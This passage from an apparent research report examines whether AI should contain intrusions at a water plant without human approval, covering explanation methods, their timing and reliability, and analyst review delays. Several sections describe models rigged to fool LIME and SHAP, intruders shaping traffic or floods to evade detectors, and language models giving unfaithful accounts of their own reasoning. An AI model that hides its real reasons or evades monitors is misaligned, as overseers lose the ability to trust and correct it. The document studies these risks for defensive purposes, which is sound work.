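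It is hard to establish how common such approval rules are, because there appears to be no reliable public count of operators that permit automatic containment, and none that separates OT from office networks. A useful survey would need separate questions about each action, not general ones about AI in security, because a company can let AI rank its alerts and still forbid it to disconnect anything. The same utility might also let software isolate an office laptop at any hour but never an engineering workstation.

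### Whether human approval can keep pace

Joe Slowik, who directs cybersecurity alerting strategy at the American company Dataminr, told the Infosecurity Europe conference in June 2026 that security processes with a human in the loop "just don't adapt to new adversary timescales". He thinks organisations that rely on human analysts alone are doomed to fail, but according to Infosecurity Magazine he also said that people will still make the decisions, with AI to help them keep up. His example was React2Shell, a software vulnerability that attackers exploited within hours, while an all-human team might have needed days to report on how to respond. This example supports faster analysis, which Dataminr's automated alerting products are meant to provide, but it doesn't show that a machine should isolate a workstation without being asked.

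An opinion essay in The Cipher Brief, an American national-security publication, goes further, arguing that the whole cycle runs at human speed as long as a person handles the "decide" step, however fast the software before it. The essay relies on the Zero Day Clock, an industry tracker of the average time between the publication of a vulnerability and its first observed use in an attack. That average fell below a year around 2021, below a month in 2025, and below both a week and a day in 2026. These figures strongly support faster patching but provide little evidence about containment, which is timed from an alert inside the defender's own network.

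The essay also treats cyber defence as the easier case for autonomy, because mistakes there do not put lives at risk on the scale of military strikes. This argument is reasonable for an office network but much weaker for a water plant, where a defensive action can do physical harm.

Tran wants AI to do the analysis and people to authorise the action. She argues that software may lack information about whether a maintenance window is open or a production line is in mid-cycle, and that a change to an industrial controller can't always be undone in seconds. She also points out that an attacker who takes over an autonomous security platform can change every machine connected to it. Requiring human approval limits that damage, provided the attacker hasn't also captured the approver's account. Her employer sells a platform built on this division of labour. Her main cases are patches and configuration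 changes, which a company can usually postpone until the morning. She says little about isolating an active intruder, where delay does the most harm.

David Mussington, a former senior official at CISA, takes a related position in a paper for the Institute for Critical Infrastructure Technology, which SC Media summarises in *The deferral trap*. He argues that institutions are wrong to treat a delay in adopting AI as safe, because attackers keep improving in the meantime. But he also wants human judgment to be a structural requirement before anyone acts on "consequential" outputs. If "consequential" covers stopping the pumps but not capping the workstation's traffic, his rule would allow immediate action at 02:40. If it covers both, his rule would produce the same wait as Tran's.

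Some of the caution concerns only language models. Marcus Fowler, chief executive of Darktrace Federal, says in SC Media's *CISA issues joint guidance on secure use of AI in OT systems* that relying first on them for safety decisions in OT creates unacceptable risk, because they are unpredictable and hard to explain. His company sells AI security, so he may also have competitors in mind. His objection applies less to a fixed rule that caps connections after five unfamiliar controllers.

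Computer Weekly's *Assume autonomy* argues for letting machines act within limits, under four conditions. The system must have information about what an asset does and what depends on it; its scope for action must start narrow and widen only as confidence in it grows; people must be able to roll back its actions quickly; and the team must understand why it acts. The last condition requires an explanation, but it does not require the system to pause before each action. The article offers no measurements, and its capitalised terms, such as "Trusted Autonomy", sound like product marketing. Its conditions still sort the water plant's options fairly well. Staff can lift a traffic limit in moments, but restoring the town's water after it stops flowing may take hours.

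The same article calls an analyst who approves automated decisions without context an "operational liability". The Cipher Brief essay turns this worry into too neat a dilemma, in which a reviewer either redoes the machine's work, leaving little point in using the machine, or serves little purpose himself. A person can check an alert without repeating the analysis. At 02:40, for example, the operator could phone the engineer whose account has just logged in and ask whether he is at the plant. The call might take a minute, and the answer could be more useful than any explanation of the score. But it helps only if somebody is awake to make the call and the engineer picks up before the new program reaches the controller.

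## Producing the explanation: computing time and accuracy

Software can explain the 02:40 alert in between a thousandth of a second and about a second, depending on the detector and the explanation method. That is short compared with the few minutes the plant has to isolate the workstation. Computing time becomes a problem when thousands of alerts arrive at once. A more basic problem is that a fast explanation may be wrong about why the detector raised the alarm.

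### How SHAP divides a score

To divide a detector's score among the input features, SHAP uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing a team's winnings among its members. A feature's effect can depend on what else the model knows, so the rule compares the score with and without that feature for every combination of the other features. For a model with n features, the share of feature i is

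φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of features that excludes i. |S| is the number of features in the set, and v(S) is the model's average score when given only those features. The factorials weight the sets so that φᵢ equals feature i's average contribution over all possible orders of adding the features.

Suppose the water plant's detector uses three features: the number of unfamiliar controllers the workstation contacts (N), a login outside normal hours (H) and the rate of new connections (R). These are invented scores for the alert:

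| Features the model knows | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.10 |
| N | 0.40 |
| H | 0.16 |
| R | 0.28 |
| N and H | 0.76 |
| N and R | 0.52 |
| H and R | 0.40 |
| N, H and R | 0.94 |

Adding N raises the score by 0.30 if the model has no other inputs, by 0.60 if it already has H, by 0.24 if it has R, and by 0.54 if it has both. These increases are weighted by 1/3, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/3, so N's share is 0.10 + 0.10 + 0.04 + 0.18 = 0.42. The same calculation gives 0.24 for H and 0.18 for R. The three shares add up to 0.84, the difference between the final score of 0.94 and the starting score of 0.10.

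The operator could conclude from the shares that the unfamiliar controllers account for half of the rise, but the shares don't show how the features interact. A late login adds only 0.06 on its own but 0.36 when the controllers are already included, so the combination is what looks suspicious. *Enhancing Network Security Management in Water Systems using FM-based Attack Attribution* (2025) criticizes methods that use only a model's inputs and outputs for missing such interactions, which it says are inherent in water systems, where sensors and equipment affect one another. Software can also compute Shapley values for pairs of features, but that takes longer.

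Three features have eight combinations, and each additional feature doubles the number. With 39 features, a realistic number for a network detector, there are about 550 billion combinations. Even at a microsecond each, explaining one alert would take more than six days.

Scoring only a sample of the combinations and estimating the shares from it can save time. In the tests in *PolySHAP* (2026), running time grows in proportion to the sample size, and in realistic applications calls to the model take up most of it. The operator can therefore choose almost any speed by accepting a larger error. Halving a random sampling error usually takes four times as many samples. Two runs on the same alert may also produce different shares, which is awkward if an analyst and an auditor each run the software.

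### The shortcut for decision trees

Many detectors combine many decision trees. A random forest trains its trees separately and averages their answers, while XGBoost, a widely used software library, trains them one after another so that each corrects the errors of those before it. Because a tree checks only a few features on the way to a leaf, the end point that holds its answer, TreeSHAP can go through each tree once, keeping running totals that cover all the combinations of features without listing them. It then adds up the results for all the trees.

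*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) gives TreeSHAP's running time as proportional to T × L × D², where T is the number of trees, L the number of leaves and D the depth. Doubling the depth therefore quadruples the time, even without the extra leaves that deeper trees usually have. In the *QuadraSHAP* (2026) benchmark, TreeSHAP took about 0.01 milliseconds per case with the smallest artificial trees and 169 to 254 milliseconds with the largest. On one collection of texts it took 1.7 seconds.

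TreeSHAP's results are exact, but only for a particular method of filling in the features left out of each calculation. One variant uses the proportions of training records that followed each branch of the tree, and another takes values from a reference set of records. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* explains that the two give different shares whenever features are correlated. The features at the water plant would certainly be correlated, since a machine that contacts many new controllers also opens new connections quickly. Two products advertised as using SHAP could therefore give different main reasons for the same alert.

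Researchers are still making TreeSHAP faster. *Quadrature-TreeSHAP* (Wettenstein, Mitchell and Yu, 2026) rewrites the calculation as the area under a curve and measures the curve at eight fixed points, which removes most of the slowdown for deep trees. On 12 XGBoost benchmarks, the method was between 1.06 and 10.59 times as fast as TreeSHAP on an ordinary processor. An earlier method, Linear TreeSHAP, is also fast but accumulates rounding errors.

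### LIME and logic-based explanations

LIME works with any model. It makes many slightly altered copies of the alert, scores each one with the detector, and fits a simple model to the scores, giving more weight to copies that more closely resemble the original. In the notation of Neupane and colleagues, the simple model g minimises L(f, g, w) + Ω(g). The first term measures how far g departs from the detector f near the alert, using the weights w, and the second penalises complexity in g. Scoring the copies, often thousands of them, takes most of the time.

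There is little good evidence on LIME's speed in intrusion detection. *Explainable AI Frameworks for Trustworthy Autonomous Cyber Defense System* (2026), an unreviewed preprint, reports average computing times of 45 milliseconds for LIME and 320 for SHAP. But it used a slow, sampling-based version of SHAP on a random forest when TreeSHAP was available, so the comparison is unfair to SHAP. Repeated LIME runs on the same alert also produced different lists of top features, with an average overlap of 0.71, where 1 means identical.

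A logic-based explanation instead identifies facts about the alert that are enough to guarantee the detector's decision. Uccello and Nadjm-Tehrani (2025), in *Feature Attribution in 5G Intrusion Detection*, test one such method, VoTE-XAI, which works on tree ensembles. VoTE-XAI starts with all the feature values and tries removing them one at a time. It leaves a value out if the remaining values still guarantee the alert whatever the removed value might have been, and otherwise keeps it. The resulting explanation is minimal, meaning that removing any other value would break the guarantee.

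If the plant's detector raises an alert at scores above 0.7, N and H may not be sufficient to trigger one, even though together they give 0.76 in the table. That figure is an average, and an unusually low connection rate might bring the score below 0.7. VoTE-XAI would list only N and H if every possible connection rate still led to an alert. This guarantee is its main advantage over SHAP, though it covers only what the detector would do, not whether the workstation is really under attack.

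### One alert or five thousand

Tolay's design for automated response included no measurements, but *Beyond Detection Accuracy* (Tolay, 2026), an August preprint, reports the time taken by predictions and explanations on the same computer. The data come from CICIoT2023, a public collection of traffic from 105 internet-connected devices under 33 types of attack. More than half of its 46.8 million records were exact duplicates, which Tolay removed so that a detector could not score well in the test by recognising records from its training. Tolay then trained three tree-based detectors on the same five million records to tell attacks from harmless traffic, using 39 features. For the timing, Tolay used TreeSHAP to explain batches of 1 to 5,000 records, half of them attacks.

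| Detector | Prediction, one alert | Explanation, one alert | Explanation, 5,000 alerts | False alarms per million harmless records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single decision tree | 0.05 ms | 1.3 ms | 5.6 s | 9,718 |
| XGBoost | 0.27 ms | 3.3 ms | 1.5 s | 4,605 |
| Random forest | 14 ms | 126 ms | 701 s | 2,269 |

The random forest's explanation for a single alert takes an eighth of a second, which is 38 times as long as XGBoost's but too short to matter to someone waiting at a screen. For 5,000 alerts, it takes nearly 12 minutes, 476 times as long as XGBoost's. The ratio grows because most of the 3.3 milliseconds XGBoost needs for a single alert is fixed overhead that occurs once per batch, so its time per alert falls to 0.3 milliseconds in the larger batch. The forest takes about 0.14 seconds per alert regardless of batch size.

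Suppose malware on the water company's office network triggers 20 alerts a second. The forest's software can explain about seven a second. After five minutes it has explained roughly 2,100 of 6,000 alerts, and a new alert, which could be the one about the engineering workstation, has to wait nine minutes. By then an intruder may have changed the controller's program. With XGBoost there would be no queue. An intruder who knew that the plant required an explanation before every isolation could start such a flood on purpose.

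Random forests may not always be this slow to explain. Tolay allowed the forest's trees a depth of 20 and XGBoost's a depth of 8, and because TreeSHAP's formula squares the depth, this difference alone accounts for a factor of about six. The code also differs, since the standard SHAP package uses XGBoost's own software for XGBoost models, according to Wettenstein and colleagues. They expected their faster method to appear in an earlier version than the one Tolay used, so the XGBoost figures probably benefit from it. *From Decision Trees to Boolean Logic* (2025) also reports that an algorithm for graphics processors ran much faster in XGBoost's version than in another implementation. A plant whose forest is slow to explain could therefore try shallower trees, better code, or sharing the alerts among several computers before giving up explanations.

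The measurements are also limited to one author and one dataset, and no journal has reviewed them. Tolay timed the 5,000-alert batches only once. The computer had a recent Intel processor and 32 gigabytes of memory, far more than a small gateway beside a pump would have, so Tolay doesn't claim the times apply to such hardware. The traffic came from consumer-type devices, not industrial controllers.

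Uccello and Nadjm-Tehrani compared SHAP with VoTE-XAI on 3,600 genuine attacks from three datasets of 5G mobile-network traffic, using XGBoost as the detector. SHAP took an average of 30 to 34 milliseconds to explain each alert, and VoTE-XAI took 1 to 2. The difference hardly matters for one alert, but explaining 5,000 alerts one by one would take roughly 160 seconds with SHAP and 10 or less with VoTE-XAI.

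That advantage may not hold elsewhere. Tolay reports that SHAP took 3.3 milliseconds to explain a single XGBoost alert, a tenth of the time in the 5G study, with a different computer, model and software. Nadjm-Tehrani also helped to develop VoTE-XAI, so an independent comparison would be useful. The short times are for finding one minimal explanation, but an alert may have hundreds. Finding all of them took 0.5 to 9 seconds per alert in two of the collections. In the third, which has 478 features, it took about 17 hours on average for one type of attack. The 5G study therefore suggests finding one explanation immediately and others only if time allows.

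### Text from a language model

An analyst may prefer sentences to a list of weights. A language model can write those sentences, but it produces text one small piece at a time, and each piece requires another pass through the network, so longer explanations take longer. The detector for energy control systems took a median of 0.91 seconds to detect and explain an attack. That is about 275 times as long as TreeSHAP took on a single XGBoost alert, but still a small part of a five-minute budget.

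Some language models act as the detector and give reasons for their own decisions, while others only reword what a separate method has found. *ExAI5G* (Sheikhi, Kostakos and Loven, 2026) takes the second approach for 5G networks. Its detector is a neural network, and a language model turns a logical rule and the five most influential features into three or four bullet points. The paper's headline time of 2.48 milliseconds does not include writing the explanation.

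Rewording introduces its own mistakes. *ExAI5G* instructed the language model to call a feature's value "high" if the feature had pushed the detector towards its decision and "low" if it had pushed against it, which confuses the size of a value with its influence. For one harmless record, in which a connection had been open for nearly nine minutes, three of the four language models called the time low and the fourth called it high. An automatic check gave the texts 0.91 to 0.99 out of 1 for faithfulness, but it tested whether the wording matched the direction of influence, so texts that made this mistake could still score well. Two security experts gave the models averages of only 3.3 to 4.1 out of 5. At the water plant, describing eleven unfamiliar controllers as a low number would be worse than giving the bare figure.

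### Stability and faithfulness

Stability is the degree to which an explanation stays the same when the input barely changes. To measure it, Tolay made tiny changes to the traffic statistics of 100 records, keeping only versions for which the detector gave the same answer with nearly the same confidence. Tolay then compared the five most influential features before and after. The overlap is the number of features on both lists divided by the number on at least one. It averaged 0.89 for the random forest, 0.87 for the single tree and 0.78 for XGBoost. XGBoost's median was 0.67, which is the overlap when one of the five features changes (4/6).

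The detector with the fastest explanations in a flood also had the least stable ones. Replacing one feature in five may not matter if the top two stay the same, but an analyst who sees different reasons for two similar alerts could mistake them for separate problems. For all three detectors, the sizes of the shares also changed more for attacks than for harmless traffic, which is a problem because attacks are the cases where someone has to act on the explanation.

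Stability doesn't guarantee faithfulness. Software that printed "unfamiliar controllers" under every alert would be perfectly stable but often wrong. A faithful explanation also has to change if a tiny change makes the detector rely on another feature. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) explains why faithfulness is hard to measure in language models. Nobody can observe their decision process directly, so researchers use substitute tests, and the conclusions vary with the task and the model. Faithfulness is easier to measure in tree ensembles because software can follow every branch, which also makes VoTE-XAI's guarantee possible.

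Even for tree-based models, explanation methods can give different results. Uccello and Nadjm-Tehrani found features that appeared in more than 80 per cent of VoTE-XAI's minimal explanations but to which SHAP assigned almost no importance. For one kind of network scan, the total number of bytes appeared in about 92 per cent of the minimal explanations but had a SHAP value of about zero. However, VoTE-XAI never missed the features that SHAP ranked highest.

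They take this as a weakness of SHAP, but both methods may be right. A feature can be necessary to guarantee an alert and still change the score very little on average. The disagreement matters when an analyst takes a SHAP value of zero to mean that a feature is irrelevant, because changing that feature might have cancelled the alert.

Neither method establishes what the attacker did. A detector may react to a consequence of the attack, and a faithful explanation will then point to that consequence. *Conditional Attribution for Root Cause Analysis in Time-Series Anomaly Detection* (2026) tests a method for tracing alarms to the sensor or device where the problem began. On SWaT, the water-treatment testbed, the method's three highest-ranked components did not include a correct one for 14 of 36 attacks. An operator who trusted such a ranking might check the wrong pump while the dosing continued.

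An explanation can also make a feature seem indispensable when it isn't. XGBoost's own importance ranking gave most of the weight to a feature called Number, which alone separated attacks from harmless traffic very well. When Tolay removed it and retrained the detector, accuracy hardly changed, because other features carried much the same information. A defender who blocked only the traffic pattern identified in the explanation would probably leave the intruder other ways to do the same thing.

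### Manipulated explanations

An attacker can mislead an analyst by manipulating the explanation without changing the detector's answer. Tolay cites work by Slack and colleagues, who fooled LIME and SHAP in 2020. Both methods test a model on artificial inputs, which often look different from real ones. Slack's team built models that detected these inputs and gave unbiased answers to them, but still discriminated on real cases. The explanations therefore reflected the unbiased answers and hid the discrimination.

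This trick requires control of the model, so the risk comes from a dishonest supplier or a compromised update. An ordinary intruder can change only the traffic, but the stability tests show that small changes in traffic can alter the listed reasons without cancelling the alert. An intruder might therefore add connections that resemble routine maintenance, hoping the explanation lists them first and the analyst dismisses a correct alarm. None of the tests here establishes how well that would work against a live SOC.

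Sheikhi and colleagues warn that an attacker who knows their extracted logical rules could design traffic to avoid them. If the plant's rule is triggered by contact with more than five unfamiliar controllers, an intruder who has read it could avoid it by contacting only five.

### Do language models give their real reasons?

When a language model both raises an alert and explains it, there is no separate calculation to check the explanation against. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tests such explanations by measuring whether they help an observer predict the model's answers to similar cases. A model first answers a question, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explains its answer. Other models then predict its answer to a slightly different case, once without the explanation and once with it. If explanations raise their accuracy from 70 to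 80 per cent, they have provided a third of the possible 30-point improvement.

Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of cases, the explanations delivered 11 to 37 per cent of the possible improvement. They also helped more than explanations written by other models, even stronger ones, which suggests that models have some knowledge of their own reasoning. But 5 to 15 per cent of the explanations were so misleading that all five predicting models got the next answer wrong after reading them. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue straight into four men rather than swerve into four women, explaining that it would take no active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it swerved into the four men.

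A similar mistake could be dangerous at the water plant. Suppose a language model's explanation for flagging the workstation is the late login. The operator phones the engineer, learns that he is working late, and dismisses the alert. If the model actually reacted to commands sent to the controllers, and would have flagged them at noon as well, the call doesn't show that the alert was false, because someone else may be using the engineer's account at the same time.

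The cases came from health, business and ethics, and the models date from 2025, so the percentages may not apply to current models or to network alerts. Evidence is mixed on whether larger models explain their answers more faithfully. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) asked models to edit an input just enough to change their own answer, then checked whether the answer changed. Each doubling of a model's size raised the success rate by about 12 percentage points. Mayne and colleagues saw faithfulness rise with size in two families of open models but found no clear trend among commercial ones, and think the effect fades once a model is moderately capable. A utility that runs a very small model on its own computers to keep its logs private should therefore expect less faithful explanations.

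Two other papers are more sceptical. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that current tests of faithfulness don't suit language models' self-explanations, partly because a model can give a different answer and explanation each time it receives the same input. Asking for an explanation can also make the answer less accurate. *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (2026) finds that wording alone can change what models report about their own state. Rewording a prompt could therefore change the reasons a model gives for the same decision.

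For these reasons, a language model that rewords the output of another method is the safer choice, provided the screen also shows the original figures. The rewording can still be wrong, as in *ExAI5G*, but an analyst can spot the error by checking it against those figures.

### Faster explanations and their price

An interpretable model saves the time that a separate explanation method would take. In Tolay's test, a single decision tree detected attacks almost as well as XGBoost, but it raised twice as many false alarms as XGBoost and four times as many as the random forest, and people have to deal with each one. The tree had a depth of 20, so a path could contain up to 20 conditions, which few operators would want to read in the middle of the night.

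Shorter trees can lose much more accuracy. Sheikhi and colleagues trained a tree with a depth of four to distinguish eight kinds of attack from harmless traffic. The tree scored 0.487 and a random forest scored 0.989 on a measure that combines missed cases with false alarms and gives rare and common attacks equal weight. The task was harder than Tolay's, which was only to tell attacks from non-attacks. A short tree may be good enough to decide whether to limit the workstation's traffic, even if it can't identify which attack is under way.

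Another option is to train a simple model to imitate the complex one. This takes time in advance but very little during an incident. Sheikhi and colleagues trained a decision tree on their neural network's answers and obtained 16 readable rules, which agreed with the network in 99.72 per cent of test cases. That leaves about 545 disagreements among 194,829 records. The six rarest attack types account for only 583 records in total, so the rules could disagree with the network on nearly all of them and still reach 99.72 per cent. Imitation is least reliable where the training data contain few examples, and a new attack on a water plant is likely to be such a case.

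An operator can also keep the full method and use it less often. Tolay compared policies for choosing which records to explain. Explaining only the records that the detector classified as attacks saved about half the work on a test set that was half harmless, but left every missed attack unexplained. Another policy was to also explain traffic that seemed harmless but had a slightly raised score. This saved 28 to 32 per cent of the work when it covered about 90 per cent of the missed attacks, and 15 to 23 per cent when it covered about 95 per cent. On the original data, where 95 per cent of the records were attacks, the savings were below 4 per cent.

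Almost all traffic in a working plant is harmless, unlike in either of these mixes, so explaining only the alerts would save much more computing time there. At XGBoost's false-alarm rate of about half a per cent, the software could skip more than 99 per cent of the records. Undetected attacks would still go unexplained, but this matters little for containment, because the software proposes no action against traffic it classifies as harmless. Uccello and Nadjm-Tehrani leave missed attacks out of their tests for the same reason. Explaining low-scoring traffic is more useful afterwards, when staff want to know why the detector failed.

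In a flood, there may be too many alerts to explain promptly, even if nothing else is explained. The order of the queue then matters more than the time saved. The plant could put alerts about the engineering workstation and the controllers first. Even with the random forest, the workstation's explanation would be ready in about an eighth of a second, while thousands of office alerts waited. However, an intruder who starts on an office computer would have more time before anyone saw an explanation.

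## The time people need to read, judge and approve

Software can explain the 02:40 alert in a second or less, but getting a person to act on the explanation can take anything from half a minute to several hours. The time to read and approve an explanation is really a series of separate delays:

time to notice the alert + time to read the explanation + time to check it + time to reach whoever may authorise the action + time to decide.

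Reading usually takes less time than judging or approving. The plant's explanation about the workstation and its eleven controllers has 21 words, which most adults can read in about five seconds. If the operator notices the alert after a minute, checks it for two minutes and needs ten more to wake the manager who can authorise an isolation, reading takes up less than 1 per cent of the 13 minutes. Letting the operator isolate the workstation without the manager's approval would save ten minutes, far more than improving the text could.

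Checking takes longer than reading because an explanation can be correct without settling whether the activity is harmful. Analysts distinguish false alarms, where nothing relevant happened, from benign triggers, where the detector correctly reports something harmless. If the engineer is fixing a dosing fault, the explanation is still accurate, but the operator has to learn about the fault from another source, such as the engineer or the list of planned work.

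Surveys of response times give much longer delays than 13 minutes. In a 2019 survey commissioned by CrowdStrike, which sells faster response, organisations estimated that they took an average of 5 hours to triage an incident, 6 to investigate it and 31 to contain it. The delay of 7 hours and 21 minutes at DIVD, the Dutch volunteer group, was calculated from timestamps, and DIVD has nothing to sell, but this is a single case. Designers of nuclear plants commonly assume that operators will give no help in the first 10 to 30 minutes of an accident.

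Staff shortages add to the delay. *RADAMS* (Huang and Zhu, 2021) reports that SOCs for industrial control systems are usually understaffed because the work requires so much expertise. It also cites an estimate that organisations spend nearly 21,000 hours a year analysing false alarms. That is about 400 hours a week, or ten full-time jobs, which a small water company could not fill. The estimate comes from the Ponemon Institute, a research firm whose surveys are often sponsored by security vendors.

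### Reviewing alarms that are mostly false

Layman and Roden (2023), in *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate*, timed 51 people playing junior analysts as each judged 50 alarms in a row. The participants were recruited from computing students and IT security staff at an American university. Each alarm reported "impossible travel", in which one account logs in from two cities too far apart for the time between the logins. Participants could consult a guide before escalating the alarm to a senior analyst or dismissing it. Half the alarms were false for one group and 86 per cent were false for the other, which is closer to the rate in real systems.

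Participants took an average of 15.6 seconds per alarm in the first group and 21.4 seconds in the second. The two groups escalated similar shares of the true alarms, but the median share of escalations that were correct was 80 per cent in the first group and 33 per cent in the second.

Layman and Roden conclude that a high false-alarm rate makes analysts less precise, but most of the drop in precision is probably arithmetic. If the second group had escalated the same proportions of true and false alarms as the first, only about 40 per cent of its escalations would have been correct, because it saw many more false alarms. Both groups judged about three quarters of their alarms correctly.

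The results also give a rough idea of how useful a reviewer is. On average, people in the second group escalated about five of the seven true alarms and roughly ten of the 43 false ones. If each escalation had isolated a computer, they would have prevented about 33 false containments and let about two attacks continue. Isolating a machine at a water plant is a bigger step than passing an alarm to a colleague, so a real approver might prevent more false containments and miss more attacks.

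Earlier experiments that Layman and Roden review suggest that when people know an alarm is right 25, 50 or 75 per cent of the time, they tend to follow it about that often. If they lack the information to check individual alarms, they tend to accept all of them or ignore all of them. An explanation that makes checking possible could therefore prevent both habits.

### Advice under time pressure

Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023), in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, tested how time pressure changes the way people use AI advice. Members of the public chose medicines for imaginary aliens by applying a list of rules to the aliens' symptoms. The AI recommended the best medicine 60 per cent of the time, a second-best one 20 per cent and a wrong one 20 per cent. Each recommendation came with a short explanation in the form of an intermediate symptom,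 which participants could check against the rules.

In the main experiment, 316 people worked for 20 minutes. Half saw two timers, one for the whole session and one for the recommended 60 seconds per puzzle. Some participants got no AI advice, some saw it immediately, some saw it only after giving their own answer, and others got a random mixture of the three. Accuracy counts a second-best medicine as half right. The last column shows how often participants matched the AI's advice when it was wrong or second-best.

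| Advice and timing | Accuracy | Seconds per puzzle | Poor advice accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| No advice, no timer | 66% | 86 | – |
| No advice, timer | 51% | 44 | – |
| Advice at once, no timer | 77% | 76 | 41% |
| Advice at once, timer | 74% | 41 | 59% |
| Own answer first, no timer | 79% | 79 | 36% |
| Own answer first, timer | 76% | 55 | 44% |

Advice helped most when people had to hurry. Among people working against a timer, those who saw the advice immediately were 23 percentage points more accurate than those who got none, and no slower. But they accepted far more poor advice than people without a timer. This hardly reduced their accuracy, because most of the recommendations were good and half of the poor ones still earned half a point. The same readiness to agree would do much more harm if most of a detector's alarms were false.

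The AI alone would have scored 70 per cent, so people who saw its advice at once and had to hurry spent 41 seconds per puzzle to add four points. When the researchers split participants by how much poor advice they accepted, only the more critical half did significantly better than the AI alone.

Asking people to answer before they saw the advice took 14 seconds longer under time pressure and reduced acceptance of poor advice from 59 to 44 per cent. At the water plant, the screen could show the operator the workstation's connections, ask whether he would isolate it, and only then display the software's recommendation. The extra 14 seconds would matter little if he had several minutes to decide, but would take about half the available time if he had only 27 seconds.

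A smaller experiment with 159 people gave weaker results. The same participants worked both with and without timers, and they did not accept poor advice significantly more often under time pressure. Those who had already worked with a timer kept hurrying after it was removed, which may have hidden the effect. SOC analysts who often have to rush could likewise hurry through an alert that leaves them plenty of time.

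Choosing medicines for aliens is very different from defending a water plant. Participants had all the facts on the screen, no relevant experience, and only a small bonus at stake. Experienced operators might be better at resisting bad advice because they know what normal operation looks like.

### Do explanations help people reject wrong advice?

Swaroop and colleagues showed an explanation with every recommendation, so their experiments cannot separate the effect of the explanation from the effect of the advice. In 2021 Gagan Bansal and colleagues compared AI advice with and without explanations, using tasks such as judging product reviews and answering law-school admission questions. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer, whether it was right or wrong, but no more accurate than when they saw only the answer and the AI's confidence in it.

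Explanations can also make people less likely to accept wrong advice from an AI. In 2023 Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues had people solve mazes with an AI's help. Explanations had this effect when the maze was hard to solve alone and the explanation made the AI's answer much easier to check. The researchers think people weigh the effort of checking against what they expect to gain from it.

If that is right, the explanations useful to an operator are the ones he can check quickly. He can compare "eleven controllers instead of the usual three" with the connection log in a few seconds. A SHAP share of 0.42 for unfamiliar controllers gives him nothing to look up. It might make the alert seem more scientific, and so make him more willing to agree without improving his judgement.

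One risk is automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated recommendation without looking for evidence against it. Singh, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2025) warn in *ContextBuddy* that the usual remedies can overcorrect. Delaying the AI's advice reduces blind agreement, but experienced analysts who already distrust the AI may then ignore correct advice.

### Do explanations speed up the response?

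Many researchers expect a good explanation to save the analyst time. In *Domain Knowledge Aided Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Intrusion Detection and Response* (2020), Islam, Eberle and colleagues report that their method provides "a faster decision or response". They reduced 78 measurements of network traffic to 22 and labelled each by whether it pointed to a breach of confidentiality, integrity or availability. An analyst who sees that most of a score comes from measurements labelled availability can guess that the attack is trying to overload a service.

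Islam and colleagues did not test their claim about faster human decisions. Nobody took part in their experiments as an analyst, and they measured only the running times of algorithms. Their detection results do show that a random forest lost almost no accuracy when it used the 22 labelled measurements.

They also combined the measurements into three scores, one for each kind of breach. Three scores would be quicker to read than 22, but the random forest then missed about a fifth of the attacks. The fastest algorithm they tried on the three scores was a simple statistical method called naive Bayes, and nearly three out of four of its alarms were false. They recommend it for quick interpretation only if somebody checks its decisions afterwards, which would use up some or all of the time saved.

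In *Cyber resilience as an organizational outcome in the age of AI*, Vatn and Grøtan (2025) reviewed ten journal articles on explainable AI and cyber resilience and found that most treat explanation as a technical product and give little attention to the people and organisations that use it. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) reports that few studies examine how different signals of trustworthiness affect analysts' decisions to escalate alerts.

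*Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (Rajhans, 2026) timed twelve security analysts and twelve graduate students as they judged simulated alerts, four with each of four kinds of explanation. The first kind was a bar showing the AI's confidence, and the second was a text of two or three sentences. The third was a counterfactual, which states what would have changed the AI's answer, such as the source address not being on the list of known threats. The fourth showed the confidence bar first and more detail on request.

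| Explanation | Correct decisions | Seconds per alert | Workload (0–100) | Decisions changed after reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence bar | 65% | 18.4 | 37.5 | 12% |
| Short text | 71% | 16.7 | 42.1 | 18% |
| Counterfactual | 78% | 21.2 | 58.3 | 19% |
| Confidence bar, detail on request | 82% | 19.1 | 49.6 | 23% |

The short text was the fastest, but less experienced participants sometimes accepted it uncritically. The confidence bar with optional detail took 2.4 seconds longer but raised the share of correct decisions by 11 percentage points, so it is the better choice in a plant with minutes to spare.

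However, Rajhans did not test alerts without explanations, so the results cannot show whether explanations save time. Each percentage comes from only 96 decisions, and the accuracy figures do not separate good recommendations from bad ones. Rajhans works for Palo Alto Networks, a vendor with an interest in such assistants, and calls the design advice preliminary.

The experiment by Singh and colleagues suggests that leaving information out can save more time than explaining it better. Thirteen people, only one of whom had experience with intrusion detection, classified network events using SHAP charts. When they saw all the measurements, they took 187 seconds per event and were right 65 per cent of the time. When an AI assistant selected the most relevant measurements, they took 142 seconds and were right 87 per cent of the time. They had the charts in both cases, so the smaller selection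 probably made the difference.

The selection also helped with false alarms. Each participant judged one false alarm per condition. Seven of the 13 recognised it with the selection, but nobody did with all the measurements on the screen. Nobody recognised it when they could switch between the two views either, and they were almost as slow as with the full set. Some said the views seemed to disagree and left them unsure. Participants always did the switching condition last, so tiredness may have contributed. At the water plant, a button marked "show everything" could make the operator hesitate at 02:40 without helping him decide.

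### When alerts arrive faster than people can review them

The experiments timed people who had the next alert in front of them. In a SOC, an alert may first have to wait for others. If one reviewer needs three minutes per alert, about as long as the novices in the *ContextBuddy* experiment, she can clear 20 an hour. With 24 arriving each hour, the backlog grows by four an hour. After five hours 20 alerts are waiting, and a new one has to wait an hour for its turn. In general, if a alerts arrive per hour and the reviewer can clear c, the wait after t hours is

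(a / c − 1) × t.

As long as alerts arrive faster than people can review them, the wait for approval grows without limit. Reviewing each alert more carefully means people review fewer alerts per hour, which makes the wait longer.

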